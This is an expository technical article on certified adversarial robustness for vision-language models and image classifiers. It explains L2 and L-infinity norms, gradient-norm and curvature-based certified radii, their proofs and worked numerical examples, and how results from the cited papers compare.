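# Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certificates for Vision-Language Models

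## What a robustness certificate for a vision-language model claims

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a model's input below a stated size can alter the model's decision. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) claims such a proof for vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image together with text. For an image and a prompt that together produce a harmless reply, the paper's theorem gives a distance in the L2 norm (defined below) and asserts that no change to the pixels smaller than that distance can make the reply harmful. The claim includes changes that no attacker has thought of yet.

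Guarantees of this form are older than VLMs. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) presented its guarantee as the first. It covered ordinary classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and gave a minimum distance that each input must move before the decision changes.

A VLM's reply is text, so a theorem about harmful replies needs a numerical definition of "harmful". Li and colleagues pass the reply to a judge, a classifier that outputs the probability that the reply is non-toxic, and count the reply as harmless if that probability is at least 0.5. In their image experiments, the judge was the Perspective API, an online service that rates the toxicity of text. The theorem covers only the judge's verdict, so a harmful reply that the judge rates as non-toxic still counts as harmless.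 The certified distance, called the Retention Score, is an average over generated variants of the image, and the theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many variants.

### Two types of vision-language model

CLIP and similar models score how well an image and a text match. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. CLIP learns these encoders by contrastive training on a very large collection of image-text pairs. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that this kind of training is the basis of many later VLMs. To use the model as a classifier, the user writes one caption per class and picks the class whose caption scores highest.

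A generative VLM joins an image encoder to a large language model and replies in text. LLaVA, one of the three open models that Li and colleagues tested, uses CLIP's image encoder and a linear layer that maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space. In the conference tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) use "VLM" only for models such as CLIP and call LLaVA and GPT-4V "large multimodal models". Li and colleagues call the generative models VLMs as well, and this wider sense is more convenient for comparing certificates.

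Certification is much easier for the CLIP type because it outputs one score per caption, so the methods for image classifiers carry over. A generative model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that existing certificates fit single perception components such as the image encoder, and that certifying the whole path from image to written reply remains difficult. Delattre and Cao also list guarantees for multimodal models as an open problem. Given these difficulties, the theorem in *Retention Score* is a strong claim.

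The certificate also covers only pixel changes of limited size. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) instead certify predictions under changes of shape, size or style, using text prompts to define the direction of each change. A change of style can alter thousands of pixels by large amounts, far more than most pixel certificates allow.

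### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often invisible to a person, that an attacker computes to alter the model's output. Images suit such attacks well because pixel values vary almost continuously. An attacker with access to the model can therefore calculate its gradient to find the direction to move every pixel for the greatest effect. Delattre and Cao cite a 2023 experiment by Carlini and colleagues in which tiny changes to the image broke the safety training of VLMs in every attempt.

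To speak of small changes one needs a measure of size. Write the image as a list of d numbers and the perturbation δ as the list of amounts added to them. Two measures dominate the literature:

- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, hence 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The two norms are related by

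‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

and for this image √d is about 388. The left-hand side is an equality when only one number changes, the right-hand side when all of them change by the same amount.

The factor of 388 matters because Li and colleagues state their certificate in L2 but run their image attack in L-infinity, with a limit of 16/255 per value (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Within that limit, an attack can change a 224 by 224 image by an L2 distance of up to 388 × 16/255, or about 24.3. An L2 certificate would need a radius that large to rule out every such attack. A radius of 1 covers much less. An L2 change of 1 can take a single colour value from 0 to 1, but if it is spread evenly over the image, it moves each value by only 1/388, about two thirds of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

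Converting in the other direction doesn't reduce the radius, since an L-infinity certificate with radius r is also an L2 certificate with radius r. All these figures depend on the scale of the pixel values. Distances are 255 times larger when the values run from 0 to 255 than when they run from 0 to 1, so a certified radius is hard to interpret without its scale.

### Attacks give upper bounds, certificates give lower bounds

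Ideally, researchers would know the minimum adversarial perturbation, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. For a generative VLM, Li and colleagues define it as the smallest change to the image that lowers the judge's non-toxic probability to 0.5. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reported that exact verification of a network with only a few hundred neurons could take hours for one input. Researchers therefore try to find upper and lower bounds on the minimum perturbation.

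A successful attack gives the upper bound. If an attacker finds a harmful image at distance 3 from the original, the minimum distance is at most 3. It may be far less, since a better attack might succeed at distance 1. A failed attack proves nothing about the minimum, which is the main weakness of testing by attack. Many defences withstood the attacks available at the time but failed against stronger ones. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a given attack works, has the same weakness.

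A certificate supplies the lower bound. If the certified radius is 0.5, the minimum is at least 0.5 whatever attack anyone invents. Together the two results place the minimum between 0.5 and 3, and both can be correct despite the gap. The model might fail just beyond the certified radius or only much further out. A model with a smaller certified radius is therefore not necessarily less robust, since its proof may be looser.

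Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) formally defined this pair of bounds in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. (Their printed definition of the upper bound requires an adversarial example at least as large as the bound, but the argument needs one that is no larger.) The same paper introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates the lower bound from a sample of gradients. Such an estimate can exceed the true minimum, in which case it is not a lower bound. Li, Chen and Ho (2023) make this distinction in *GREAT Score*, the classifier method that the Retention Score builds on. They reserve "certified radius" for a distance within which the decision provably stays the same, and say that CLEVER's score is not one. The term is not quite settled, though, since the slides by Delattre and Cao use it for the minimum adversarial perturbation itself and then derive a lower bound on that.

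### Lipschitz continuity

To prove a lower bound one needs a limit on how quickly the model's output can change. Take a function h of one variable. It is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for every x and y. The number L is a Lipschitz constant of h. On a graph, a straight line through any two points of the curve is never steeper than L.

For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is greatest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work had given the constant as 1, which is a valid bound but four times larger than necessary. Some functions have a Lipschitz constant only within a region. The slope of x² grows without limit, so x² has no global constant,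 but between −1 and 1 its slope never exceeds 2 in size, so 2 is a local constant there.

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant shrinks the certified radius, but underestimating it invalidates the proof. In *Analysis of Different Norms and Corresponding Lipschitz Constants for Global Optimization*, Paulavičius and Žilinskas (2006) warned of a similar difference when using such constants to search for a function's maximum. Too large a value slows the search, while too small a value may cause it to miss the maximum.

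Weng and colleagues explain the link between the Lipschitz constant L and robustness with a graph of the model's lead for its chosen class against the input. Two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the current point, and the curve has to stay between them. The lead therefore cannot reach zero before the falling line does, at a distance equal to the current lead divided by L.

### Two conditions with similar names

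Li and colleagues build their proof on a lemma titled "Lipschitz Continuity in Gradient Form". This is a different property from having a "Lipschitz continuous gradient", a similar-sounding phrase also used in the literature.

"Gradient form" refers to finding the constant L from the gradient, which generalizes the slope to functions of many variables. The largest gradient norm over a region serves as the function's Lipschitz constant there. Paulavičius and Žilinskas, whom both the CLEVER paper and *Retention Score* cite for this result, prove it with the mean value theorem, under which the difference between two values of the function equals the gradient at some intermediate point multiplied by the displacement. The region should be convex, so that the straight path between any two of its points stays inside. Image changes measured in L2 require the gradient's L2 norm, while changes measured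 in L-infinity require its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

A Lipschitz continuous gradient is a gradient that itself changes at a bounded rate:

‖∇h(x) − ∇h(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖.

The bound K, the gradient-Lipschitz constant, limits how sharply the function bends and leaves its steepness open. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls it the curvature constant. Neither constant determines the other, as a few functions on the whole real line make clear:

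| Function | Smallest Lipschitz constant of the function | Smallest Lipschitz constant of its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100 | 0 |
| x² | none | 2 |
| \|x\| | 1 | none (the slope jumps at 0) |
| sin(100x)/100 | 1 | 100 |

The third row matters in practice because ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, has the same kind of kink as |x|. A ReLU network can have a Lipschitz constant, but its gradient generally jumps and so has none. Weng and colleagues extended their first-order guarantee to ReLU networks by using one-sided derivatives. They derived a second guarantee from the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, but had to restrict it to networks with smooth components such as tanh. The stronger requirement can give a larger radius. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) credits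 Singla and Feizi with showing this for shallow networks, where a global bound on the change of the gradient gave larger certificates than a global bound on the gradient.

The VLM certificate relies on the first condition. In the lemma, the judge's probabilities for two images differ by at most L times the distance between the images. The proof never bounds how fast the gradient changes.

Careful researchers have confused the two in print. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which documents a software library for attacks and defences, describes CLEVER as based on "a Lipschitz constant for the gradients of the classifier's logits", where logits are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Taken literally, that is the curvature constant. But at each sampled point, their algorithm subtracts the gradient of the rival class's logit from the gradient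 of the chosen class's logit and records the norm of the result. This result is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so its largest norm is an ordinary Lipschitz constant. To estimate the curvature constant, the algorithm would have to compare gradients of one function at two different points and divide by the distance between them.

### What every certificate needs

A certificate of this family bounds how much a number can change, so the decision must be expressed as a number rather than a label or a sentence. For a generative VLM, that number is the judge's probability. The certificate also needs a margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival. With a non-toxic probability of 0.9 and a toxic probability of 0.1, the margin is 0.8, and it falls to zero at the judge's threshold of 0.5. The certificate then needs a constant that limits how fast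 the margin can fall as the image changes, or how fast the margin's gradient can change. Finally, it needs a region around the image in which that constant has been established. Weng and colleagues use a ball of radius R and never certify a distance greater than R, however large the margin, because the function may be steeper outside the ball than the constant allows.

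## How a bound on the gradient gives a safe radius

A gradient-norm certificate divides the margin by a bound on how steeply the margin can fall. Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017 that no perturbation shorter than this quotient can change a classifier's decision. Weng and colleagues proved a slightly more general version a year later, as Theorem 3.2 of the CLEVER paper. In both theorems the classifier gives every class j a score f_j(x) and chooses the class c with the highest score. For a single rival class j, the margin at image x is

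g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The rival can overtake only if g falls to zero, so the proof has to show that g stays positive at x + δ for every sufficiently small perturbation δ.

### The proof

Join x to x + δ by a straight segment, and let t run from 0 to 1 along it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in g is the integral of its rate of change along the segment:

g(x + δ) − g(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

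The gradient ∇g lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel value. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Hölder's inequality limits an inner product by the sizes of the two lists:

|⟨a, δ⟩| ≤ ‖a‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Norms paired in this way are dual to each other. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1.

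Now suppose that ‖∇g‖_q is at most L at every point of the segment. The integrand then never drops below −L · ‖δ‖_p, so

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖_p.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖_p < g(x)/L, so class j cannot overtake within that distance. The same argument applies to every other rival, each with its own constant L_j, and the certified radius is the smallest of the results:

r = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j.

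If an attacker wants one particular wrong class, only the quotient for that class matters. Weng and colleagues state this targeted version as a corollary.

In an invented example, a model scores an image 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the margin between them has a Lipschitz constant L of 2 in the L2 norm. The margin is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3. After a change of length 0.2, the margin is still at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Suppose a third class, "fox", has a score of 0.1 and its margin has a constant of 3.5. Its margin of 0.7 is larger than that of "dog", but the certified radius falls to 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, so the class with the second-highest score does not always determine the radius.

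At a distance of exactly g(x)/L, the margin may be zero, meaning a tie. Both original theorems include this boundary case. Luo and colleagues exclude it by requiring the perturbation to be strictly smaller, which makes their statement safer.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, points out that the margin is meaningless without the constant. Multiplying every score in the example by 10 raises the cat–dog margin to 6 and L to 20. The radius is still 0.3, as it should be, because the model makes the same decision on every image.

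Weng and colleagues say their proof is simpler because it uses neither the mean value theorem nor Hölder's inequality. It assumes that g is Lipschitz continuous, which immediately gives the last inequality above. But they still have to obtain L from the gradient, for which they cite a lemma by Paulavičius and Žilinskas whose proof uses both. That proof, written out only for two variables, has a gap. It changes one coordinate at a time, takes each partial derivative at a different point, and then treats the pair as the gradient at a single point, though there may be no point where the gradient equals that pair. The lemma is still correct, because integrating along the straight segment proves it in any number of dimensions.

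### What fails without each assumption

If the region isn't convex, the segment from x to x + δ can leave the area where L holds. Suppose the region consists of two separate patches, with g equal to 1 on one and −1 on the other. The gradient is zero throughout the region, so L would be 0 and the certified radius infinite, yet the two patches get different decisions. Convexity is easy to meet in practice, because balls in any of the usual norms are convex, and so is the set of valid images, whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the maximum gradient can be taken over the overlap of the two, which may lower L and never raises it, since it ignores points that aren't images.

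Differentiability matters because the proof recovers the change in g from its gradient, and this fails if g can jump. In their later paper on CLEVER, Weng and colleagues discuss a defence that rounds each pixel to a small number of levels before the network sees it. The rounding makes g constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and the formula would again give an infinite radius. Yet a tiny change that pushes a pixel over a threshold can alter the scores abruptly.

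The kinks of a ReLU network are harmless by comparison, because the output is continuous there. Each kink occurs where a unit switches on or off, and there are finitely many on-off combinations, so a line segment crosses only finitely many kinks. Weng and colleagues cut the segment at these points, apply the mean value theorem on each piece and add up the changes. L is then the largest one-sided slope in any direction over the region. Luo and colleagues extend the result similarly using the Clarke subdifferential, which at a kink contains the limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits.

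The constant must also bound the slope throughout the region, not just at the image itself. For example, a margin of 0.6 might fall at a slope of 0.1 for the first 0.2 units of distance and at a slope of 5 after that. Dividing the margin by the slope at the image gives a radius of 6, but the margin reaches zero at about 0.32. Sampled gradients, as in CLEVER, can miss the steep part too, and Goodfellow (2018) cautions in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* against treating an estimated bound as an actual one.

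### Choosing the size of the region

The certified radius is g(x)/L if the Lipschitz constant L holds globally. If L holds only on a ball of radius R around x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and g(x)/L.

A larger R raises the cap, but the larger ball may include steeper parts of the function, which would raise L. The following invented figures for a margin of 0.6 show the effect.

| Ball radius R | Largest gradient norm L in the ball | 0.6/L | Certified radius |
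|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The theorem holds for every R, so one may use whichever gives the largest result. Hein and Andriushchenko write this maximum into their theorem and find it by binary search. The search works because R rises while g(x)/L can only fall or stay level, so the best choice is where they meet. (The paper describes its bound on the local constant as decreasing in R. It increases, and the quotient decreases.)

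Their argument for local constants is that an ideal robust classifier is almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. The steepest transition sets the global constant, which then applies even to images far from any transition. To measure the difference, they computed both kinds of certificate for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the global certificate averaged 0.69 times the local one for a network trained without regularization. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average was 0.13 for a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The local certificate was therefore up to about eight times as large. Both certificates used upper bounds on L, so part of the gap may come from how tight each bound was rather than from the true constants.

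### Exact for linear classifiers, loose for others

In a linear classifier each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, f_j(x) = ⟨w_j, x⟩. The gradient of the margin is w_c − w_j at every point, so L is simply the norm of that vector and the certified radius is

r = min over j ≠ c of ⟨w_c − w_j, x⟩ / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

Hein and Andriushchenko point out that this radius equals the minimum adversarial perturbation. For example, an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, and scores f_c = 1.2x₁ and f_j = 1.6x₂ has a margin of 1.08 − 0.48 = 0.6. The margin's gradient is (1.2, −1.6), which has length 2, so the certified radius is again 0.3. The perturbation (−0.18, 0.24) has length exactly 0.3 and moves the image to (0.72, 0.54), where both scores are 0.864 and any further step in that direction changes the decision.

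The example also shows that certifying a larger radius than the formula gives requires more information about the function than the margin and L. At least one classifier with a margin of 0.6 and L = 2 fails at 0.3, so a rule that certified more than 0.3 for every such classifier would be false.

Even for linear classifiers, the formula can underestimate the true distance when the perturbed image must be valid. The shortest perturbation may push a pixel below 0 or above 1, in which case an attacker has to leave that pixel at its limit and change others by more. Hein and Andriushchenko describe an algorithm that finds the corrected distance for a linear classifier in time proportional to d log d, where d is the number of pixel values.

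For a nonlinear classifier, the formula applies the steepest slope anywhere in the region to the whole path. Suppose the margin starts at 0.6 and, along the attacker's best path, falls at a slope of 0.5 except on one stretch of length 0.1, where the slope is 2. The steep stretch reduces the margin by 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 takes another 0.8 units, so the decision changes only at a distance of 0.9, three times the certified radius of 0.3. In an intermediate step of their proof, Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this underestimate by dividing the margin by the average gradient norm along the path. But that average depends on the perturbation, which the defender doesn't know in advance, so they replace it with the maximum over the ball.

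The perturbation's direction is another source of slack, because Hölder's inequality is an equality only when the perturbation points in the direction of steepest descent (or its equivalent for norms other than L2). In a deep network that direction usually changes from point to point, so a straight path cannot follow it throughout. The steepest point in the ball may also be far from the path.

### Bounding the margin or bounding the scores

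Hein and Andriushchenko call the constant of f_c − f_j a cross-Lipschitz constant, because it involves two classes at once. Earlier work had looked at the constant of each score separately. Separate constants also yield a valid certificate, because the triangle inequality gives

‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ ≤ ‖∇f_c‖ + ‖∇f_j‖,

but the sum on the right can be much larger than the left-hand side. A third option is to bound the whole list of scores as one vector. Luo and colleagues prove that, if the same p-norm measures changes in the input and in the scores, the radius is the margin divided by 2^(1−1/p) times the vector's Lipschitz constant. For L2 the extra factor is √2, and *Lipschitz Thinking* uses this form. It arises because the margin is the inner product of the scores with a vector that has 1 for the chosen class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, and the length of that vector is √2.

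The two-pixel classifier shows the difference in L2:

| What one bounds | Divisor | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| The margin f_c − f_j | 2 | 0.30 |
| The score vector (constant 1.6) | √2 × 1.6 ≈ 2.26 | 0.27 |
| Each score separately (constants 1.2 and 1.6) | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 | 0.21 |

The direct bound on the margin is never worse than the other two if all the constants are exact. Either of the other two can be the tighter one. For example, a third class with a very steep score would raise the constant of the whole vector without affecting the separate constants of the two classes being compared.

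Separate bounds on the scores are loosest when the scores rise and fall together. If brightening the image adds the same amount to every score, each score is sensitive to brightness, but the margin doesn't change. Only the direct bound on the margin accounts for this cancellation.

CLIP-type models can benefit from bounding the margin directly. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) writes the score for class j as α⟨z(x), p_j⟩, where z(x) is the image vector and p_j the caption vector, both of length 1, and α is a fixed scale. The margin between classes c and j is then α⟨z(x), p_c − p_j⟩. In a proof about such models, Yang and colleagues bound the change in this kind of margin directly. If the image vector moves by at most ε, the inner product changes by at most ε times the distance between the two caption vectors. For captions 0.5 apart, that is 0.5ε, whereas bounding the two inner products separately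 would allow a change of 2ε. The direct bound therefore gives a safe radius four times as large for the image vector.

A radius in pixels also requires a Lipschitz constant for the image encoder, which limits how far z(x) can move when the pixels change. *How Much Data Is Enough?* calls CLIP-style classifiers "naturally Lipschitz", but this refers to changes in the caption vectors with the image held fixed, so it does not provide this constant.

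For a generative VLM with a two-way judge, all three approaches give the same result in L2. The judge assigns probability P(x) to non-toxic and 1 − P(x) to toxic, so the two gradients are opposites. The margin is 2P(x) − 1, and its Lipschitz constant is twice that of P. The certified radius is therefore (P(x) − 0.5) divided by the Lipschitz constant of P. That constant must cover the whole path from the pixels through the written reply to the judge's verdict.

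## How a bound on the change of the gradient gives a safe radius

A curvature certificate uses the margin's gradient at the image and a bound on how much that gradient can change nearby. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.6 and the Lipschitz constant L was 2, so the gradient-norm certificate gave a radius of 0.3, however flat the margin was at the image. Suppose the gradient norm at the image is only 0.5. If the gradient can change only gradually, the margin can become steep only some distance away, so the certified radius can be larger than 0.3.

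### The derivation

Write G for the gradient norm ‖∇g(x)‖ at the image and K for the gradient-Lipschitz constant of the margin, both in the L2 norm. The change in the margin along a perturbation δ splits into a part that the gradient at x predicts and a remainder:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), δ⟩ + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ) − ∇g(x), δ⟩ dt.

Let r be the length of δ. The predicted part is at least −Gr. At the point x + tδ the gradient differs from ∇g(x) by at most Ktr, so the integrand is at least −Ktr², and the integral is at least −Kr²/2. Together,

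g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − Gr − Kr²/2.

The right-hand side falls as r grows and reaches zero at

r = (−G + √(G² + 2K·g(x))) / K.

No shorter perturbation can let the rival class overtake the predicted class. If there are several rivals, each has its own g, G and K, and the certified radius is the smallest result. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab prove this formula in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. They also prove it for other norms, with the gradient measured in the dual norm.

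The equivalent form r = 2g/(G + √(G² + 2Kg)) avoids dividing by K. For K = 0 it gives g/G, the exact distance for a linear margin, which is 1.2 in the example. Any positive K gives a smaller radius. The table shows how fast the radius shrinks as K grows, for g = 0.6, G = 0.5 and L = 2.

| K | Curvature certificate | Gradient-norm certificate | Both bounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
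| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The last column comes from the same integral. At distance s from the image, the gradient norm is at most the smaller of G + Ks and L. For K = 10, this limit rises from 0.5 to 2 over the first 0.15 units of distance, which reduces the margin by at most 0.1875. The limit then stays at 2, so the remaining margin of 0.4125 covers another 0.206 units. The total radius of 0.356 is larger than either certificate gives alone.

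The curvature certificate beats g/L exactly when the lower bound on the margin is still positive at the distance g/L. Substituting that distance gives g − Gg/L − Kg²/(2L²) > 0, or

K < 2L(L − G)/g.

In the example, the threshold is 2 × 2 × 1.5/0.6 = 10, which is why the two certificates agree at K = 10. If the margin is no steeper anywhere else than at the image, G equals L and the threshold is zero, so the curvature bound can't give a larger radius.

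The names of these certificates are confusing because authors count different derivatives. Entesari and colleagues count the derivatives evaluated at the image, so they call g/L "zeroth-order" and the curvature certificate "first-order". Most other authors count the derivative they bound, which makes the same certificates first-order and second-order. Weng and colleagues, for instance, call the Hessian-based version of CLEVER second-order.

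### Searching for the nearest point on the boundary

The closed formula uses the margin and its gradient at a single point. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, had earlier used bounded curvature to search for the decision boundary itself, where g = 0. The minimum adversarial perturbation is the distance from x to the nearest such point. They replace the condition g = 0 by a weight η on the margin:

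d(η) = min over z of [½‖z − x‖² + η·g(z)].

For points on the boundary, the second term is zero, so the bracketed expression equals half the squared distance. The minimum over all points cannot exceed the minimum over boundary points, so every d(η) is a lower bound on half the squared minimum distance to the boundary. If d(η) is positive, √(2d(η)) is a certified radius. The dual problem is to maximize d(η) over η, which gives the best bound.

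Computing d(η) is normally hard because an optimizer can get stuck in a local minimum of the bracket, and a value above the global minimum proves nothing. Bounded curvature removes this difficulty. The eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian measure how sharply the margin bends, with positive values for upward bending and negative values for downward. If they all lie between a negative number m and a positive number M, the bracket is convex for every η from −1/M to −1/m, and gradient steps lead to its global minimum. Singla and Feizi take up to 20 such steps for each η and adjust η by bisection up to 30 times.

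If the final point lies on the boundary, its distance from the input is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so the certified radius cannot be any larger. On MNIST, this happened for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of test images with networks of two, three and four layers trained to have low curvature. Without that training, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

For most images, then, η reaches its limit of −1/m while the margin is still positive. Singla and Feizi report the distance to the final point as the certificate in these cases too, which is valid but smaller than necessary. Suppose the margin is linear, with value 0.6 and slope 0.5, and the curvature bounds are m = −10 and M = 10. The search stops at η = 0.1, at a point only 0.05 from the image, but d(0.1) is 0.05875, which certifies a radius of √(2 × 0.05875), or about 0.34. The closed formula gives 0.30, and the true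 distance is 1.2. Some of the very small certificates in the paper are probably due to reporting the distance instead of the radius certified by d(η).

### Why K explodes with depth

Either method needs proven curvature bounds that hold for all inputs. In a two-layer network, the Hessian of the margin is a product of fixed weight matrices and the second derivatives of the activation function (the nonlinear function applied to each neuron), and only these derivatives depend on the input. Because they have known limits, Singla and Feizi set each one to its extreme values to get one matrix that bounds the Hessian from above and another from below. They take m and M from the eigenvalues of these matrices. The certificate uses only m, since only downward bending brings the margin to zero sooner.

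In deeper networks, the Hessian also contains the first derivatives of the activations, and a sum with one term per hidden layer bounds its norm. Each term includes the square of the product of the weight matrices' norms up to that layer. A product of norms is already a loose Lipschitz bound, and squaring it makes the Hessian bound even looser.

To see how loose the bound was, they compared it with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found at test images. The figures below are averages over pairs of classes, for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer trained on attacked MNIST images. The penalty in the last two columns is an extra training term that discourages a large K.

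| Layers | Largest curvature found, no penalty | Proven K, no penalty | Largest curvature found, with penalty | Proven K, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Deeper networks have more curvature, but the proven bound grows far faster than the curvature found. By the closed formula, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a margin of at least K × 0.5²/2. With the proven bound, K = 343,582, that is about 43,000, which no ordinary network reaches. With the curvature found at the test images, K = 87, it would be about 11, plus whatever the slope at the image requires. The curvature between the test images may be higher, so the true K lies somewhere between 87 and 343,582.

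### Training against the bound

For the last two columns, Singla and Feizi add a penalty γK to the training loss, where the weight γ is 0.01. K depends only on the network's weights and the pair of classes, so an optimizer can reduce it like any other part of the loss. In the four-layer network, accuracy fell from 98.22% to 97.83%, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from zero to 93.41%.

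This full training method combines the penalty with attacked images, which come from a dual problem similar to the certificate's. The penalty alone achieves most of the gain. Certified accuracy rose from zero with standard training to 88.33% for three-layer networks and 89.61% for four-layer networks with γ = 0.01.

Singla and Feizi then compared their training with CROWN-IBP and COAP, two methods that pass bounds on every neuron's value through the network. At a radius of 1.58 on MNIST, the certified accuracies were:

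| Layers | Curvature training | Best interval-type method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% |

The curvature-trained networks also kept standard accuracy above 95%, compared with about 90% for networks with interval-type training. At the smaller radius of 0.5, their lead in certified accuracy was only about three to four percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the lead nearly disappeared in deeper networks, with 49.6% against 48.08% for four layers at radius 1.58.

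Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size of the penalty γ. At radius 1.58, the four-layer MNIST network reached 53.19% with γ = 0.07, but only 6.25% with γ = 0.01, the value found to work best at radius 0.5.

These percentages may also somewhat overstate certified accuracy against all classes. Unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi certify only against the class with the second-highest score, so a third class could still get the highest score within the same radius. Their figures suggest that this is uncommon. For the two-layer sigmoid network with full curvature training, the average certificate was 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the lowest-scoring one. But these averages can't rule it out for a particular image.

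They also compared their certificate with CROWN's on the same networks. CROWN bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions. The averages cover 150 correctly classified MNIST images.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | Standard | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | Standard | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | Penalty, γ = 0.01 | 0.406 | 1.053 |

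On a four-layer network not trained for low curvature, CROWN's average radius was about 40 times larger than the curvature certificate's. The curvature certificate is therefore a poor choice for existing deep networks, at least with this K, but it is a good choice for networks trained with the bound.

Local bounds can also enlarge this certificate. For a two-layer network with standard training, they raised the average certificate from 0.50 to 0.58. With the penalty, they made little difference (1.57 against 1.60). The procedure takes the current certificate as the radius of the ball, recomputes the curvature bound and repeats this five times. The description leaves unclear whether the last certificate is valid, because it may exceed the radius of the last ball, and the local K is a proven bound only inside that ball. For deeper networks, a simple local version gave no significant improvement.

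### Why ReLU networks have no finite K

The gradient of a ReLU network generally jumps where a unit switches on or off. The jump happens over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite K can bound the gradient's rate of change.

This failure is easy to miss in a computation because a ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its Hessian is zero at almost every image. Setting K = 0 on the basis of that Hessian would give a certified radius of g/G, which is valid only if no kink lies within that distance.

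Smooth activations avoid the problem. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), looks like ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope is the sigmoid function, whose own slope never exceeds 1/4, so softplus has K = 1/4. Singla and Feizi also built a certificate for two-layer ReLU networks from a quadratic function that never exceeds the margin. Its average certified radius was 0.59, against 0.50 for a version of CROWN. They also prove that averaging a network's output over noisy inputs bounds the curvature of the averaged network.

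A function can have a finite K without having a second derivative everywhere. Entesari and colleagues give the example of ELU, an activation equal to x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, which they say their method covers and a Hessian-based method does not. This is correct for α = 1, where the slope is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1. For any other α, the slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, so ELU has no finite K.

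### Building K from the layers

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* derives K from a rule for two functions applied in sequence. Let u be the inner function and v the outer one, with Lipschitz constants L_u and L_v and gradient-Lipschitz constants K_u and K_v. (For functions with several outputs, the gradient becomes the Jacobian, the table of all partial derivatives.) In the L2 norm, the combined function has a constant of at most

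K_u·L_v + K_v·L_u².

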